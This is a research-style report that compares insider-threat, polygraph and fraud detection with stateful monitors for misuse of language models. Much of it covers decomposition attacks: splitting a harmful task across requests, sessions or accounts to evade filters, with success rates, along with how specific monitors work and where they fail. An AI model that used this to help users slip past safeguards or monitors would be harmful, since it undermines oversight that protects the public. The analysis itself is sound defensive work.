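Convicted users mentioned weapons about 13 times as often as the other group, but both groups argued over ideology equally often. In statistical models of all 74 people, conviction was associated with talk of violent action, planning and logistics, but not with ideological or hateful content. A University of Bath press release, *Potential terrorists can be identified from social media posts, new research shows* (2024), adds that the signals appeared up to four years before the crime, and that ideology and hate lowered the estimated probability of action.

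This supports the threat assessors' claim that preparation is more revealing than anger. But the hand-coded comparison covers only 20 people, despite the large number of posts. About 95 of the convicted group's posts were about weapons, and one or two gun enthusiasts among the ten could have written most of them. The chi-square tests treat each post as independent, so they make the difference look more certain than it is.

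Conviction is also an imperfect stand-in for violence. Only ten of the 26 had been convicted of murder or violent assault. Seven had been convicted of possessing terrorism-related weapons or materials, and would be expected to talk about weapons. Convicted users wrote 91% of the collected posts on Iron March but only 10% of those on Discord, so a model could do well partly by recognizing how people wrote on Iron March.

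People on a forum write for an audience. They boast, recruit and try to shock, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a courthouse door mainly wants the answer. Forum results may therefore overestimate how much talk of violence a chat log would contain, or underestimate how many practical questions. Individual cases, such as the soldier in Las Vegas who asked ChatGPT about fireworks, can't show whether either is true. None of these studies compares attackers' search histories or chatbot conversations with other people's, so nobody can calculate from them how much more often attackers ask any particular question.

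### Reading only the text

The comparison studies suggest that a reviewer who has only a chat log should give more weight to practical preparation than to hatred or extreme opinions. For the man who lost custody of his children, a question about the judge's parking space would matter more than a tenth complaint about her ruling. But the complaints make the question worrying. The people in these studies were already extremists, had already made threats or had already alarmed someone, so the studies don't show how informative the same question would be from an ordinary user.

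The reviewer should also keep "absent" separate from "unknown", as the TRAP-18 does. A user may have hit someone, or have friends, without ever mentioning it in the log. Brugh and colleagues had news coverage and court documents about known terrorists and still could not rate half of the items. Software that treats every missing sign as reassuring would underestimate some dangerous users, while filling the gaps with guesses would produce false evidence against harmless ones.

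### A study that would settle it

A convincing study would need chat histories from people who later attacked or tried to attack someone, cut off at fixed points such as a month and a week before the attack or attempt. Researchers would mix them with histories from ordinary users and from people likely to resemble attackers, including crime writers, gun owners and parents in custody disputes. They would choose the warning signs in advance, and the raters would not know whose history they were reading. The same study could test whether the order of the requests helps identify attackers beyond what their content does.

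Measuring a monitor's recall would take far fewer cases than measuring its false-positive rate. If a monitor flagged 40 of 50 attackers, its recall would probably lie between 66% and 90%, which is a precise enough estimate to be useful. But to be 95% confident that its false-positive rate was below one in a million, researchers would have to run it on about 3 million harmless histories without it flagging any. Software would have to read them, and human raters could check at most a sample.

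Almond and colleagues call for studies that follow people forward from the moment of a threat, possibly in partnership with the police. For a provider, this would mean recording the monitor's scores now and checking them against later crimes. Hindsight couldn't influence the scores, but it could take many years for enough attacks to occur. And if a provider reports a user, the police visit him and no attack follows, the researchers can't tell whether the alarm was false or the visit prevented an attack.

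## What insider-threat and fraud detection have achieved

Employers and banks have spent decades looking for signs of harm in sequences of permitted actions. An employee may open a confidential file, plug in a memory stick and stay late, and all three may be part of her job. A bank customer may deposit $9,000 in cash whenever he has that much. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues describe insider threats as combinations of activities that might each be authorized and legitimate in another context. This closely resembles decomposition, in which someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests.

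Banks are good at detecting stolen cards but much worse at detecting money laundering. Employers have so few confirmed cases of insider threats that researchers mostly work with invented ones.

### The critical path

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal, Shaw and Sellers give a widely used account of how employees turn against their organizations. They reviewed cases of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence and described four elements that tend to build up in roughly the same order.

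Predispositions are what a person brings to the job, such as heavy drinking, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, or friends in a hostile organization. Stressors, such as debt, bereavement or a bad performance review, then put pressure on those weaknesses. Concerning behavior is what colleagues can notice, for example arguments, absences, security violations or unreported foreign travel. The last element is a poor response by the organization, in which managers ignore the behavior, investigate it badly or dismiss the person abruptly.

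That fourth element has no counterpart in the pathway to violence, which describes only the attacker's own progress. One of Shaw and Sellers's examples is a chief information officer whose company fired him for monitoring executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said afterward that he did it because security staff had treated him in a humiliating way. In one study they cite, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage of critical computer systems.

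Most of the figures behind the model describe only offenders, so they have the same weakness as the studies of violent attackers. In one study of insiders who passed secrets to a foreign government, 92% had at least one bad experience at work beforehand. But that category includes poor reviews, stressful conditions and personality clashes, and most loyal employees have probably had one of those too. Shaw and Sellers also apply the model to Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British in 1780. He had debts, war injuries, a record of brawling and a grudge against Congress, and George Washington didn't realize how disaffected he was. The model fits him very well, but it might also fit some generals who stayed loyal.

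Insiders may talk less than people who plan violence. In a study of insider attacks on financial firms' computer systems, someone else had specific information about the plan in 31% of cases. The comparable figure in the Secret Service's study of school attacks was 81%.

Shaw and Sellers admit that the ability to predict who will commit a harmful act is "not well established". They suggest giving employees points for each risk factor, mainly to help investigators decide which suspects to look at first. An employer could fill in much of their model from its personnel files, but an AI company has no such files on its users. A later overview by Shaw, published by the British research center CREST, adds "crime scripts", the steps people take to carry out a particular kind of offense. A chat log is more likely to contain those steps than to contain a record of someone's reprimands.

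### Practicing on invented employees

Automating insider detection requires records of real insiders, which companies hardly ever release. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chimera* that the logs contain private and commercially sensitive information, labeling them is expensive, and companies change their systems so often that old records soon become misleading.

Researchers therefore rely on synthetic data. Glasser and Lindauer's *Bridging the Gap* describes the origin of the most popular collection, the CERT dataset, released in 2013 and named after a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. The dataset simulates 500 days of logons, emails, web browsing and file copying in a large organization, with a few scripted malicious insiders among the staff. One of them starts logging in after hours, copies data to a removable drive, uploads it to WikiLeaks and leaves the organization.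 The dataset also includes personality scores, which some researchers use to raise the suspicion scores of employees with risky profiles.

Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT dataset. Nearly half relied on version 4.2, which has 70 insiders among 1,000 users. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, which is more realistic, with 5 insiders among 4,000. If a hypothetical detector had 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, about 86% of the users it flagged in version 4.2 would be insiders, compared with about 9% in version 6.2.

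| | Version 4.2 | Version 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders caught | 56 of 70 | 4 of 5 |
| Innocent users flagged | 9 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are real | 86% | 9% |

Jurišić and Tomičić call the inflated results a "performance bubble". They add that researchers rarely report how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find one insider, the number an employer would most want to know.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports a recall of 81% on version 4.2 of the CERT data, with 58% of flagged users being insiders. The system caught 57 of the 70 insiders and flagged 42 innocent people. With the same recall and false-positive rate on version 6.2, it would catch four insiders and flag about 180 innocent people, so only about 2% of the people it flagged would be insiders. The paper also wrongly describes the CERT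 data as a real enterprise dataset.

In the same paper, a simple system of rules and thresholds produced about 80 false alarms a day, but requiring supporting evidence from behavior, emails and the sequence of events reduced that to about six. This supports the idea that a monitor should check whether several signs fit together instead of counting them. However, the researchers regard email as only one complementary source of evidence, and a chatbot company has little except text.

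Newer datasets use language models to make the simulation more detailed. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that the CERT data contain no chat threads, project tickets or other records typical of a modern office. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, language models play the employees of a 20-person organization for a month and carry out 15 kinds of attack. Existing detectors did substantially worse on these logs than on older datasets, and all of them lost accuracy when conditions changed between training and testing. But about a fifth of the log entries belong to attacks, so the results are a poor guide to false alarms in an ordinary office, where attacks are much rarer. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), threats make up only 1% of log messages. But language models both wrote the messages and looked for the threats, and a model may more easily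 recognize a threat that a similar model invented.

Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, use the CERT data more cautiously, to study what traces insiders leave. Short attacks mostly showed up as activity at times when the user was normally inactive. For longer attacks, the amount of activity also helped detection, but it stopped helping once the researchers added noise from other users. Finding the few most unusual periods was enough to recognize a long attack, without modeling the order of events.

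If that carried over to chatbots, a monitor might work well by finding the few most revealing exchanges in a long history. But the scripted insiders all had some unusual days, while someone who carefully splits up a project may have none. Beadles and Cain also chose the weights for combining their two signals based on what worked best on the test data, so their detection scores look better than they would on new data. Jurišić and Tomičić report that detectors cope better with slow attacks if they examine sessions, days and weeks together, so a monitor that looks only at the past day would work poorly against a patient user.

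### A red team in a real company

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a much more realistic test. The test used computer activity records from about 5,500 employees at an unnamed company, with roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. An independent red team (experts who play the attacker) added invented misconduct, based on known cases, to the records of suitable employees. Researchers used a system called PRODIGAL to look for the additions before they learned what the red team had done.

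Senator and colleagues reported results for the first two months, when the invented insider activity affected about 0.2% of users. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.29, well below the chance level of 0.5, to 0.98. Much depended on whether a detector happened to examine the kind of activity the invented insiders used. One that examined web addresses did badly because the insiders hardly used the web for their schemes.

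In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues extended the test to 16 months and 54 insertions. The best detector changed from month to month, and nobody could have known in advance which it would be, so the researchers combined the detectors' scores automatically, without using labels. The combination had a monthly AUC between 0.75 and 0.93, on average within 5% of that month's best detector.

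The system ranked about 150,000 user-days (one person's activity on one day) in a month. Even at an AUC of 0.85, an average of about 22,500 innocent days would rank above a malicious one, which is further down the list than any analyst would read.

PRODIGAL was still useful because it ranked a few malicious days very high. In one scheme, three colleagues planned to steal the company's intellectual property and start a rival firm. The misconduct made up only about half a percent of their computer activity that month. The red team ran this scheme twice in October 2012, and the best detector ranked one of the conspirators' days 17th the first time and 13th the second. An analyst working down that detector's list would have reached that day quickly. If she had recognized it as suspicious, she could then have looked at the person's other days and contacts.

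Goldberg and colleagues also tested detectors for particular schemes, such as sabotage or the theft of intellectual property. These usually did worse than the general combination, even on schemes similar to the ones they were designed for. They ranked a few closely matching days very high and missed most of the rest. Writing a separate pathway for each kind of AI misuse might likewise produce excellent leads on cases that closely match a pathway and very few on variations.

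Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the detector's true precision, recall or false-alarm rate. They treated all the real employees as innocent, so flagging a real thief among them would have counted as a false alarm. The red team also kept each scheme within a calendar month, although about a third of known insider cases take longer.

After an alarm, an employer can often find out more, while an AI company usually has nobody to ask except the user. Senator and colleagues note that the facts needed to explain odd behavior may be in personnel records, project assignments or work schedules. If someone opens hundreds of unfamiliar files because she has just changed teams, her manager can quickly confirm this.

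### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

US security agencies have also used polygraph tests to try to find disloyal employees. The National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 with ten spies. It assumes an accuracy index (the same measure as AUC) of 0.90, which is higher than the reviewers thought the polygraph could achieve. An agency can set the test to catch most spies or to avoid flagging most loyal staff.

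| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 5% |

Neither setting gives the agency a short list that contains most of the spies. The first leaves about 1,600 people to investigate. The second leaves only 41 but clears eight spies, and the agency may relax its other precautions because it trusts the test. The reviewers worried about both this false sense of security and the harm to loyal employees.

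The same test would give far more reliable results in a criminal investigation. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on how the test was set. The National Research Council therefore warns against assuming that a test that works on suspects will also work for screening.

Investigators and routine screeners also ask different questions. An investigator can ask a suspect whether he took a certain file home yesterday. A screener has to ask something like whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and an honest man may hesitate because he remembers a conversation with his wife. A monitor that scans everyone's chats for "malicious intent" has a similarly vague target, while an investigator who already knows about a particular fraud can look for something much more definite.

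All 57 studies that the reviewers used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. The reviewers expected the polygraph to be less accurate in real screening, particularly against spies who had learned to beat it. They concluded that it was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. If agencies used it anyway, the reviewers advised, they should treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against the employee. Agencies had no better test to give people who failed the polygraph, whereas doctors can follow an unreliable screening test with a more accurate one.

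The reviewers thought polygraph screening might deter some people and lead others to confess, because both effects depend on what employees believe about the test. A chat monitor could deter misuse in the same way, even if it caught few people.

### Why card-fraud detection works

Fraudulent card payments are rare too. A public dataset that researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles helped release covers two days of European card payments in September 2013. It contains 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, or about one in 580. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, put worldwide card fraud losses in 2023 at about 6.6 cents per $100 spent. One in 580 is fairly close to the one in 800 in the more realistic CERT data, so the base rate alone can't explain why banks are better at detecting fraud than employers are at detecting insider threats.

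Banks have far more confirmed cases than insider-threat researchers do. When a thief uses someone's card, the owner usually notices the payment and disputes it to avoid paying for it, which gives the bank a transaction labeled as fraud. A large bank collects many thousands of these labels, including examples of thieves' latest methods, and can retrain its software on them. Some labels are wrong because customers sometimes dispute purchases they really made, but insider-threat researchers would still benefit greatly from labels like these.

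A bank can also check an odd-looking payment quickly by texting the account owner to ask whether she made it. She may reply within a minute, and she has good reason to tell the truth. In most AI misuse, the account holder is the suspect, so his answer to a question about his intent is weak evidence. The main exception is a stolen account or API key, where the provider can contact the real owner as a bank would.

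False alarms do little harm in payment fraud detection. Suppose a detector catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags one honest payment in 1,000. At the base rate in the Brussels data, 58% of its alerts would be real. If it wrongly flagged one honest payment in 100, only 12% would be real, and it would flag about seven honest customers for every thief. Many banks could tolerate even that, but an employer that questioned seven loyal employees for every thief would have a more serious problem.

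Card-fraud detection is also easier than inferring intent. The bank has a record of how the owner normally spends, and it mainly needs to determine whether someone else is using her card, not why she is buying a television. When a scammer persuades the owner to make the payment herself, the usual check fails because she will truthfully confirm that she made it. The bank then has to judge why its own customer is making a payment, which is much closer to what an AI provider has to do.

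### Deposits just under $10,000

The closest legal parallel to decomposition is in money laundering. According to the National Law Review, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American financial institutions to report cash transactions above $10,000 and prohibits "structuring", or arranging transactions to evade that requirement. A man who deposits $45,000 in cash as five deposits of $9,000 so that his bank won't file a report commits an offense, although any one of those deposits would have been legal on its own, as would depositing the whole sum at once.

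Making repeated cash deposits just under $10,000 is a crime only if the depositor is trying to keep the bank from reporting them. A restaurant owner who deposits her weekend takings of about $9,000 produces the same pattern without breaking the law.

Banks must also file suspicious-activity reports on customers they suspect of money laundering or other crimes. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, along with nearly 21 million reports of large cash transactions. Investigators seem to follow up on very few of the suspicious-activity reports. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. The median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports.

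The 4% figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because the trade group wants lighter rules and investigators can search the reports without telling the bank. But a bank that never hears what became of a report can't tell whether its suspicion was right, so it can't improve its detector as it does for stolen cards. Banks are also encouraged to report anything doubtful, because they may face a penalty for missing a launderer, while an unnecessary report costs them much less.

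*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, examined what happened when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) acted on the pattern alone and seized money from people it suspected of structuring. According to ABA Banking Journal (2017), 83% of the investigations in the sample involved money from a legal source and no violation of tax law. In those 231 cases, the owners forfeited $17.3 million, an average of about $75,000 per case. Only 9.4% of the investigations involved illegal activity or illegal money. The auditors also found 21 cases in which the IRS had compromised taxpayers' rights.

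In many of these cases the IRS may have been right about the pattern. In Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the head of the IRS's criminal division replies that the law doesn't distinguish between lawful and unlawful money, so his staff had never violated it. That seems a fair legal defense, but a major goal of the law is to track the proceeds of crime, and the pattern turned out to be a poor guide to them. The 83% figure comes from a sample of seizures, so it isn't the share of all structuring alerts that involve lawful money.

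An AI provider could easily make a similar mistake about someone who splits up a task after a refusal. A monitor might detect that he is evading a filter, but he may be a security researcher who is tired of refusals.

The IRS kept its method of detecting structuring but changed how it responded. Under an October 2014 policy, it stopped pursuing forfeiture when structuring was the only offense and the money was lawful, although structuring lawful money remained illegal. JD Supra quotes the commissioner as allowing exceptions only in unusual circumstances and with a senior executive's approval.

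### Where AI misuse fits

AI misuse resembles card fraud in some respects and insider threats in others. Providers can collect confirmed examples of scams and hacking from their own investigations, and a refusal does an honest user little harm. But the victims usually have no connection to the provider. Someone who loses money in a romance scam complains to her bank or the police, and she probably doesn't know whether a model wrote the messages, or which one. The provider therefore gets far fewer labeled examples than a bank does, even for a common crime, and almost none for planned violence.

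| Condition | Card fraud | Money laundering | Insiders | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | About 1 payment in 580 in one public dataset | Unknown | Far below 1% for serious betrayal | Much higher for scams than for planned violence |
| Confirmed labels | Plentiful, because cardholders dispute payments | Scarce, because banks seldom learn what a report led to | Very few, so researchers invent cases | Some for scams and hacking, almost none for violence |
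| Feedback | Minutes to weeks | Slow, and often none | Slow, and sometimes none | Usually slow, because victims rarely contact the provider |
| Stable identity | Strong: one card with a payment history | Fairly strong, but launderers can use other people's accounts | Strong: a known employee with a personnel file | Often weak: users can open new accounts or switch models |
| Reversible response | Yes: decline the payment and ask the owner | A report is mild, a seizure is not | Partly: a quiet check is mild, an accusation can end a career | A refusal is easy to reverse, a police visit is not |
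| Adversary's adaptation | Constant, but new frauds soon produce new labels | Launderers can change methods without the bank finding out | Insiders may know the controls and how to avoid them | Fast: users see each refusal and can try again |

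## How well monitors that keep history detect misuse of language models

In tests, stateful monitors, which use evidence from earlier requests to judge new ones, usually separate harmful projects from harmless ones better than monitors without memory. But they often raise the alarm at the wrong moment, and they flag too many harmless conversations for a service with millions of users. Researchers have no large collection of confirmed misuse cases to test on, so they invent the users and have language models write most of the conversations.

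### Rereading the whole conversation

The simplest stateful monitor is a language model that rereads the conversation whenever a new message arrives. Chen and colleagues proposed one in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). As Pramod and colleagues describe it, the monitor reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and halts the conversation if the estimate crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues tested ten models in this role. A small model with carefully written instructions performed better and cost much less than reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

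Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from the same collection, each already split into a series of requests. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, acted as the agent carrying out the tasks and also simulated the output of the agent's tools. The researchers then made a harder version of the harmful transcripts by mixing in unrelated harmless requests. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including material for two further tests, on refusals and on instructions planted by outsiders.

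They tested 17 monitor configurations on it. The four below show the main differences. All four use Gemma 4 as the monitor, with the false-positive rate held to 10%.

| Monitor | What it reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | The agent's latest message | The action in that message | 0.90 | 78% |
| Whole-history | Every message so far | The overall aim of the tasks | 0.96 | 96% |
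| Action | Every message so far | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% |
| Quote | The first request, and passages copied out of the conversation | How suspicious the agent's behavior is | 0.95 | 93% |

Monitors detect misuse better when they read the conversation history. Reading it cut the share of harmful transcripts that went unflagged from 22% to 4% and raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.09 on all nine models that ran both the single-message and the whole-history monitor. The monitor can also be small, since a model with only 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.94 when it read the whole history.

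However, the single-message monitor did surprisingly well, with an AUC of 0.90. A monitor that sees one message at a time should do poorly if each piece of a task looks harmless, as the definition of decomposition requires. The filter that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested did do poorly, with an AUC of 0.60. The higher score here suggests that most of these transcripts contain at least one message that looks bad on its own, so the benchmark may be easier than the problem that motivated it.

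Mixing in unrelated requests made little difference to detection. The AUC changed by at most 0.012 and recall fell by one to five percentage points, so the monitors could usually detect a harmful project even when other work interrupted it.

The quote monitor works in two steps. One call to the model copies out at least five passages that bear on whether the agent is doing something suspicious, and another call judges those passages without seeing the conversation. It did about as well as the monitors that read the whole conversation. Similarly, Beadles and Cain could recognize simulated insiders from a few unusual periods. Pramod and colleagues did not shuffle the requests, so their results can't show whether the order of a user's requests reveals anything that the content doesn't.

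### Choosing what to remember

Rereading takes more computation as the history grows. A monitor that rereads the whole history whenever a new message arrives will have read 465 messages by the end of a 30-message conversation, and about 4.5 million by the time an account reaches 3,000 messages. A monitor that follows an account for months therefore needs a rule for what to keep.

A monitor could keep a user's most recent requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that this works when a large share of them are harmful, but ordinary requests soon push older evidence out. They proposed scoring every request for harmfulness with a filter and keeping up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring requests in a buffer, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a language model checks the buffer for a pattern and labels the user harmful or harmless.

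The researchers tested it on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. A harmful user's history contained pieces of dangerous biology questions that well-guarded models refuse. The harmless requests were pieces of biology questions that those models answer.

| Monitor | AUC, one request at a time | AUC with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, a large general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |
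| Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small safety filter tuned for this task | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The large model gained much more than the small filter, probably because it is better at reasoning over 30 requests at once. The small filter started ahead because it was trained on examples of the same kind of split-up question, but it made little use of the extra context.

These comparisons are harder than those a provider would normally face, because even the harmless users ask technical biology questions and so look more like attackers than someone asking for a recipe would.

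With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the users whom the buffer monitor flagged were harmful. The paper's "false-positive rate" of 81% to 87% is the share of flagged users who were harmless. The share who were harmful hardly changed as harmful requests became rarer, from one in 10 to one in 4,000, while the corresponding share for the filter that judged requests one at a time fell from 16% to almost nothing.

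This looks like impressive resistance to dilution, but the result for the rarest setting is hard to interpret. If one request in 4,000 is harmful and no user sends more than 400, over 90% of the users labeled harmful will not have sent any harmful requests. No monitor could catch 90% of the users labeled harmful without flagging nearly everyone. Unless that setting used much longer histories, the 17% of flags that were correct may simply reflect the share of users labeled harmful in the sample.

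### Counting what a user has obtained

A buffer depends on the filter recognizing suspicious requests when they arrive. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that the filter cannot do this for many pieces of a divided task, because a login page or email-sending code becomes suspicious only when the same user later obtains the other parts. They would therefore keep a record of what the model has given each user, separate from any judgment of what the user seems to want.

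Experts list the components of each kind of attack. Magnet uses a row of ones and zeros to mark which components each session produced. It merges the rows from all of a user's sessions, so a component stays marked once any session has produced it. Magnet flags the user when the marked components reach a set fraction of the list for any one attack. A reviewer can see which components the user's sessions have produced and which are missing, which is easier to check than a score for malice.

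Isak and Dressman also give evidence that harmful tasks succeed more often when spread over separate sessions. In 1,080 trials with nine models and two harmful tasks, attempts succeeded 19% of the time when the whole task arrived in one message, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37% when it was spread over separate sessions. Two of the nine models showed no meaningful rise.

Sessions with none of the components add nothing to the record, so a long history of recipe requests can't hide an attack. But marks stay in the record permanently, which creates the problem that Pollanen described for systems that count indicators. Suppose an attack has five components, and an innocent web developer has a 1% chance of producing each of them in any session, independently of the others. The chance that she has produced all five is about 0.1% after 30 sessions and about 78% after 300. The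 monitor could let old marks expire or check whether the components fit together, for instance whether the login page and the email imitate the same company. But letting marks expire would help a patient attacker, and checking the fit requires the provider to keep the content as well as the marks.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

The buffer and Magnet each track one user ID, so they can't follow a project that moves to another account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that looks for related requests across all accounts as each new request arrives.

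1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model converts the same text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system compares this list with the center of each existing group of conversations. If the closest center is similar enough, the request joins that group and the center shifts slightly toward it. Otherwise it starts a new group. Groups that keep attracting the same conversations merge.
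4. Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
5. If the request is suspicious in itself, or the group's highest scores add up to more than a set amount, a language model reads the request alongside the group's most suspicious conversations. It then allows or refuses the request.

Suppose five accounts each ask for interview answers from the same invented programmer in Ohio. Each request might get a slightly raised score, too low for a refusal. But the five should be grouped together, where their scores add up and the language model can detect that five people are claiming to be one man. Its instructions are to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one.

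The system compares a request only with the centers of the groups, because comparing it with every earlier conversation would be too slow for live traffic. This added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

The researchers hid 50 hacking campaigns, each divided among several accounts, in harmless traffic that was mostly recorded work by coding agents. They used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

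| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grouping | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Grouping | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Grouping, more sensitive | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 | Ordinary, more sensitive | 85% | 9.0% |

To catch 85% of the campaigns, the ordinary monitor had to interrupt about twice as many harmless conversations as the monitor that keeps history (last two rows).

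The grouping monitor also stopped campaigns roughly 30% earlier. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the paper's measure of delay fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Some of this gain comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching them sooner, because the measure counts a missed campaign as detected only at the end. In this comparison, the ordinary monitor missed 32% of campaigns and the grouping monitor missed 15%.

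Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the gap in campaigns caught is 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower ratio and 11 at the higher one, and the false-positive rates differ. In the table, both monitors do catch fewer campaigns for a given level of disruption when harmless traffic is heavier. One likely reason is that more ordinary engineering work lands in the same groups as the attack, which makes the attack harder for the language model to pick out. A real provider might have 10,000 or a million harmless conversations for every harmful one, and nobody has published a test at those ratios.

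In a later exercise with six testers, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often when it had seen more related activity in other sessions. The rate of flags also rose with the amount of earlier text in the same conversation, but leveled off at a few thousand tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). A memory can harm innocent users, however. In this exercise, ambiguous examples stayed in the groups for too long and caused many false alarms until the researchers changed how the monitor selects its evidence.

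### When the alarm comes

Most tests of monitors count a flag as correct no matter when in the conversation it comes. Chen and colleagues gave no credit for a flag that came after the request that made the harmful goal achievable. But a monitor that flagged a harmful conversation at the first request still got full credit.

Pramod and colleagues tried to measure both whether monitors flag too early and whether they flag too late. For each transcript, they defined a harmful interval that starts when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and ends when the agent takes the step that completes the user's goal. The interval runs from message 25 to 68 in the earlier phishing example, but the median length was 10 messages. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the interval.

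| Monitor | First flag in the interval, best threshold | First flag in the interval, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 33% | 33% |
| Whole-history | 17% | 4% |
| Action | 43% | 21% |
| Quote | 50% | 38% |

The whole-history monitor had the best AUC of the four but the worst timing. Even the middle column overstates how well timed its flags were, because the researchers picked the threshold that gave the best timing on the test transcripts. A provider has to set its threshold before it knows which conversations are harmful. When the researchers instead set the threshold using a separate batch of harmless transcripts, the monitor's first flag fell in the interval in 4% of harmful cases and before it in 89%.

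Some of this is due to the scoring method. The whole-history monitor rates the user's messages as well as the agent's, and it often flagged the request that led directly to the first harmful action. That flag came one message too early to count, though it would be a very good moment to intervene. When the researchers counted only flags on the agent's messages, the best-threshold figure rose from 17% to 41%.

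Of 21 early flags examined from three of the monitors, 18 came while the agent was preparing something, such as drafting a phishing message or a forged document, or building a profile of a private individual from public pages. In two cases the agent was already doing harm and the label was a few steps late. The remaining flag had no basis, because the agent had only read its operator's own mailbox.

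A threat assessor would probably welcome most of these flags, since the pathway-to-violence model is meant to help assessors notice preparation. Whether the flags count as mistakes depends on what they trigger. If an early flag cuts off the agent, it will stop people who would never have gone on to do harm, such as a company trainer who wants a sample phishing email for her staff. An early flag that only queues the conversation for review gives the reviewer more time. The 17% and 50% figures are therefore fair measures of a monitor that blocks automatically, but they understate the value of one that alerts a person.

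The boundaries of the interval are also uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 5, labeled the first harmful action in each transcript. A model from another company labeled 40 of the same transcripts and chose the same message in 27. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, so the timing results exclude them.

### When the model refuses

Ideally, a monitor should notice when the model has already dealt with a problem. To test this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful transcripts up to the first harmful action and put a refusal in its place. Since the model never does anything harmful in these copies, they counted every flag as a false positive.

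Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of the copies on most models, although their thresholds were set to flag no more than 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. They flagged the preparation that came before the refusal, and almost never the refusal itself.

The whole-history monitor flagged 82–99% of the copies on the nine models where it had a usable threshold. On most models, it gave the refusal an average malice score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. These scores are understandable because the monitor had to judge the overall aim of the requests, and a refusal that mentions possible fraud makes that aim clearer.

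Pramod and colleagues conclude that monitors don't understand refusals correctly. This conclusion is reasonable if the monitor's job is to stop the agent, because after a refusal there is nothing left to stop, and a flag uses up a reviewer's time. It is much less convincing if the job is to learn about the user, who wanted the same thing whether or not the model agreed. A provider that ignored refused requests would lose some of its best evidence of what users intend.

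Every copy in the test comes from a project that the researchers designed to be harmful. The test therefore includes no honest users whom the model refused by mistake, such as a security researcher or a nurse, and these are the people a provider should worry about most here. If monitors treat a refusal as confirmation of malice, a mistaken refusal could also count as evidence against these users.

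### From a benchmark to a real service

About two-thirds of the transcripts in the decomposition part of Pramod and colleagues' benchmark are harmful. The whole-history monitor has 96% recall and a 10% false-positive rate there, so about 95% of its flags are correct. By Bayes' rule, that share would be much lower on a service where harmful projects are rare.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Share of flags that are correct |
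|---|---|
| About 2 in 3, as in the benchmark | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

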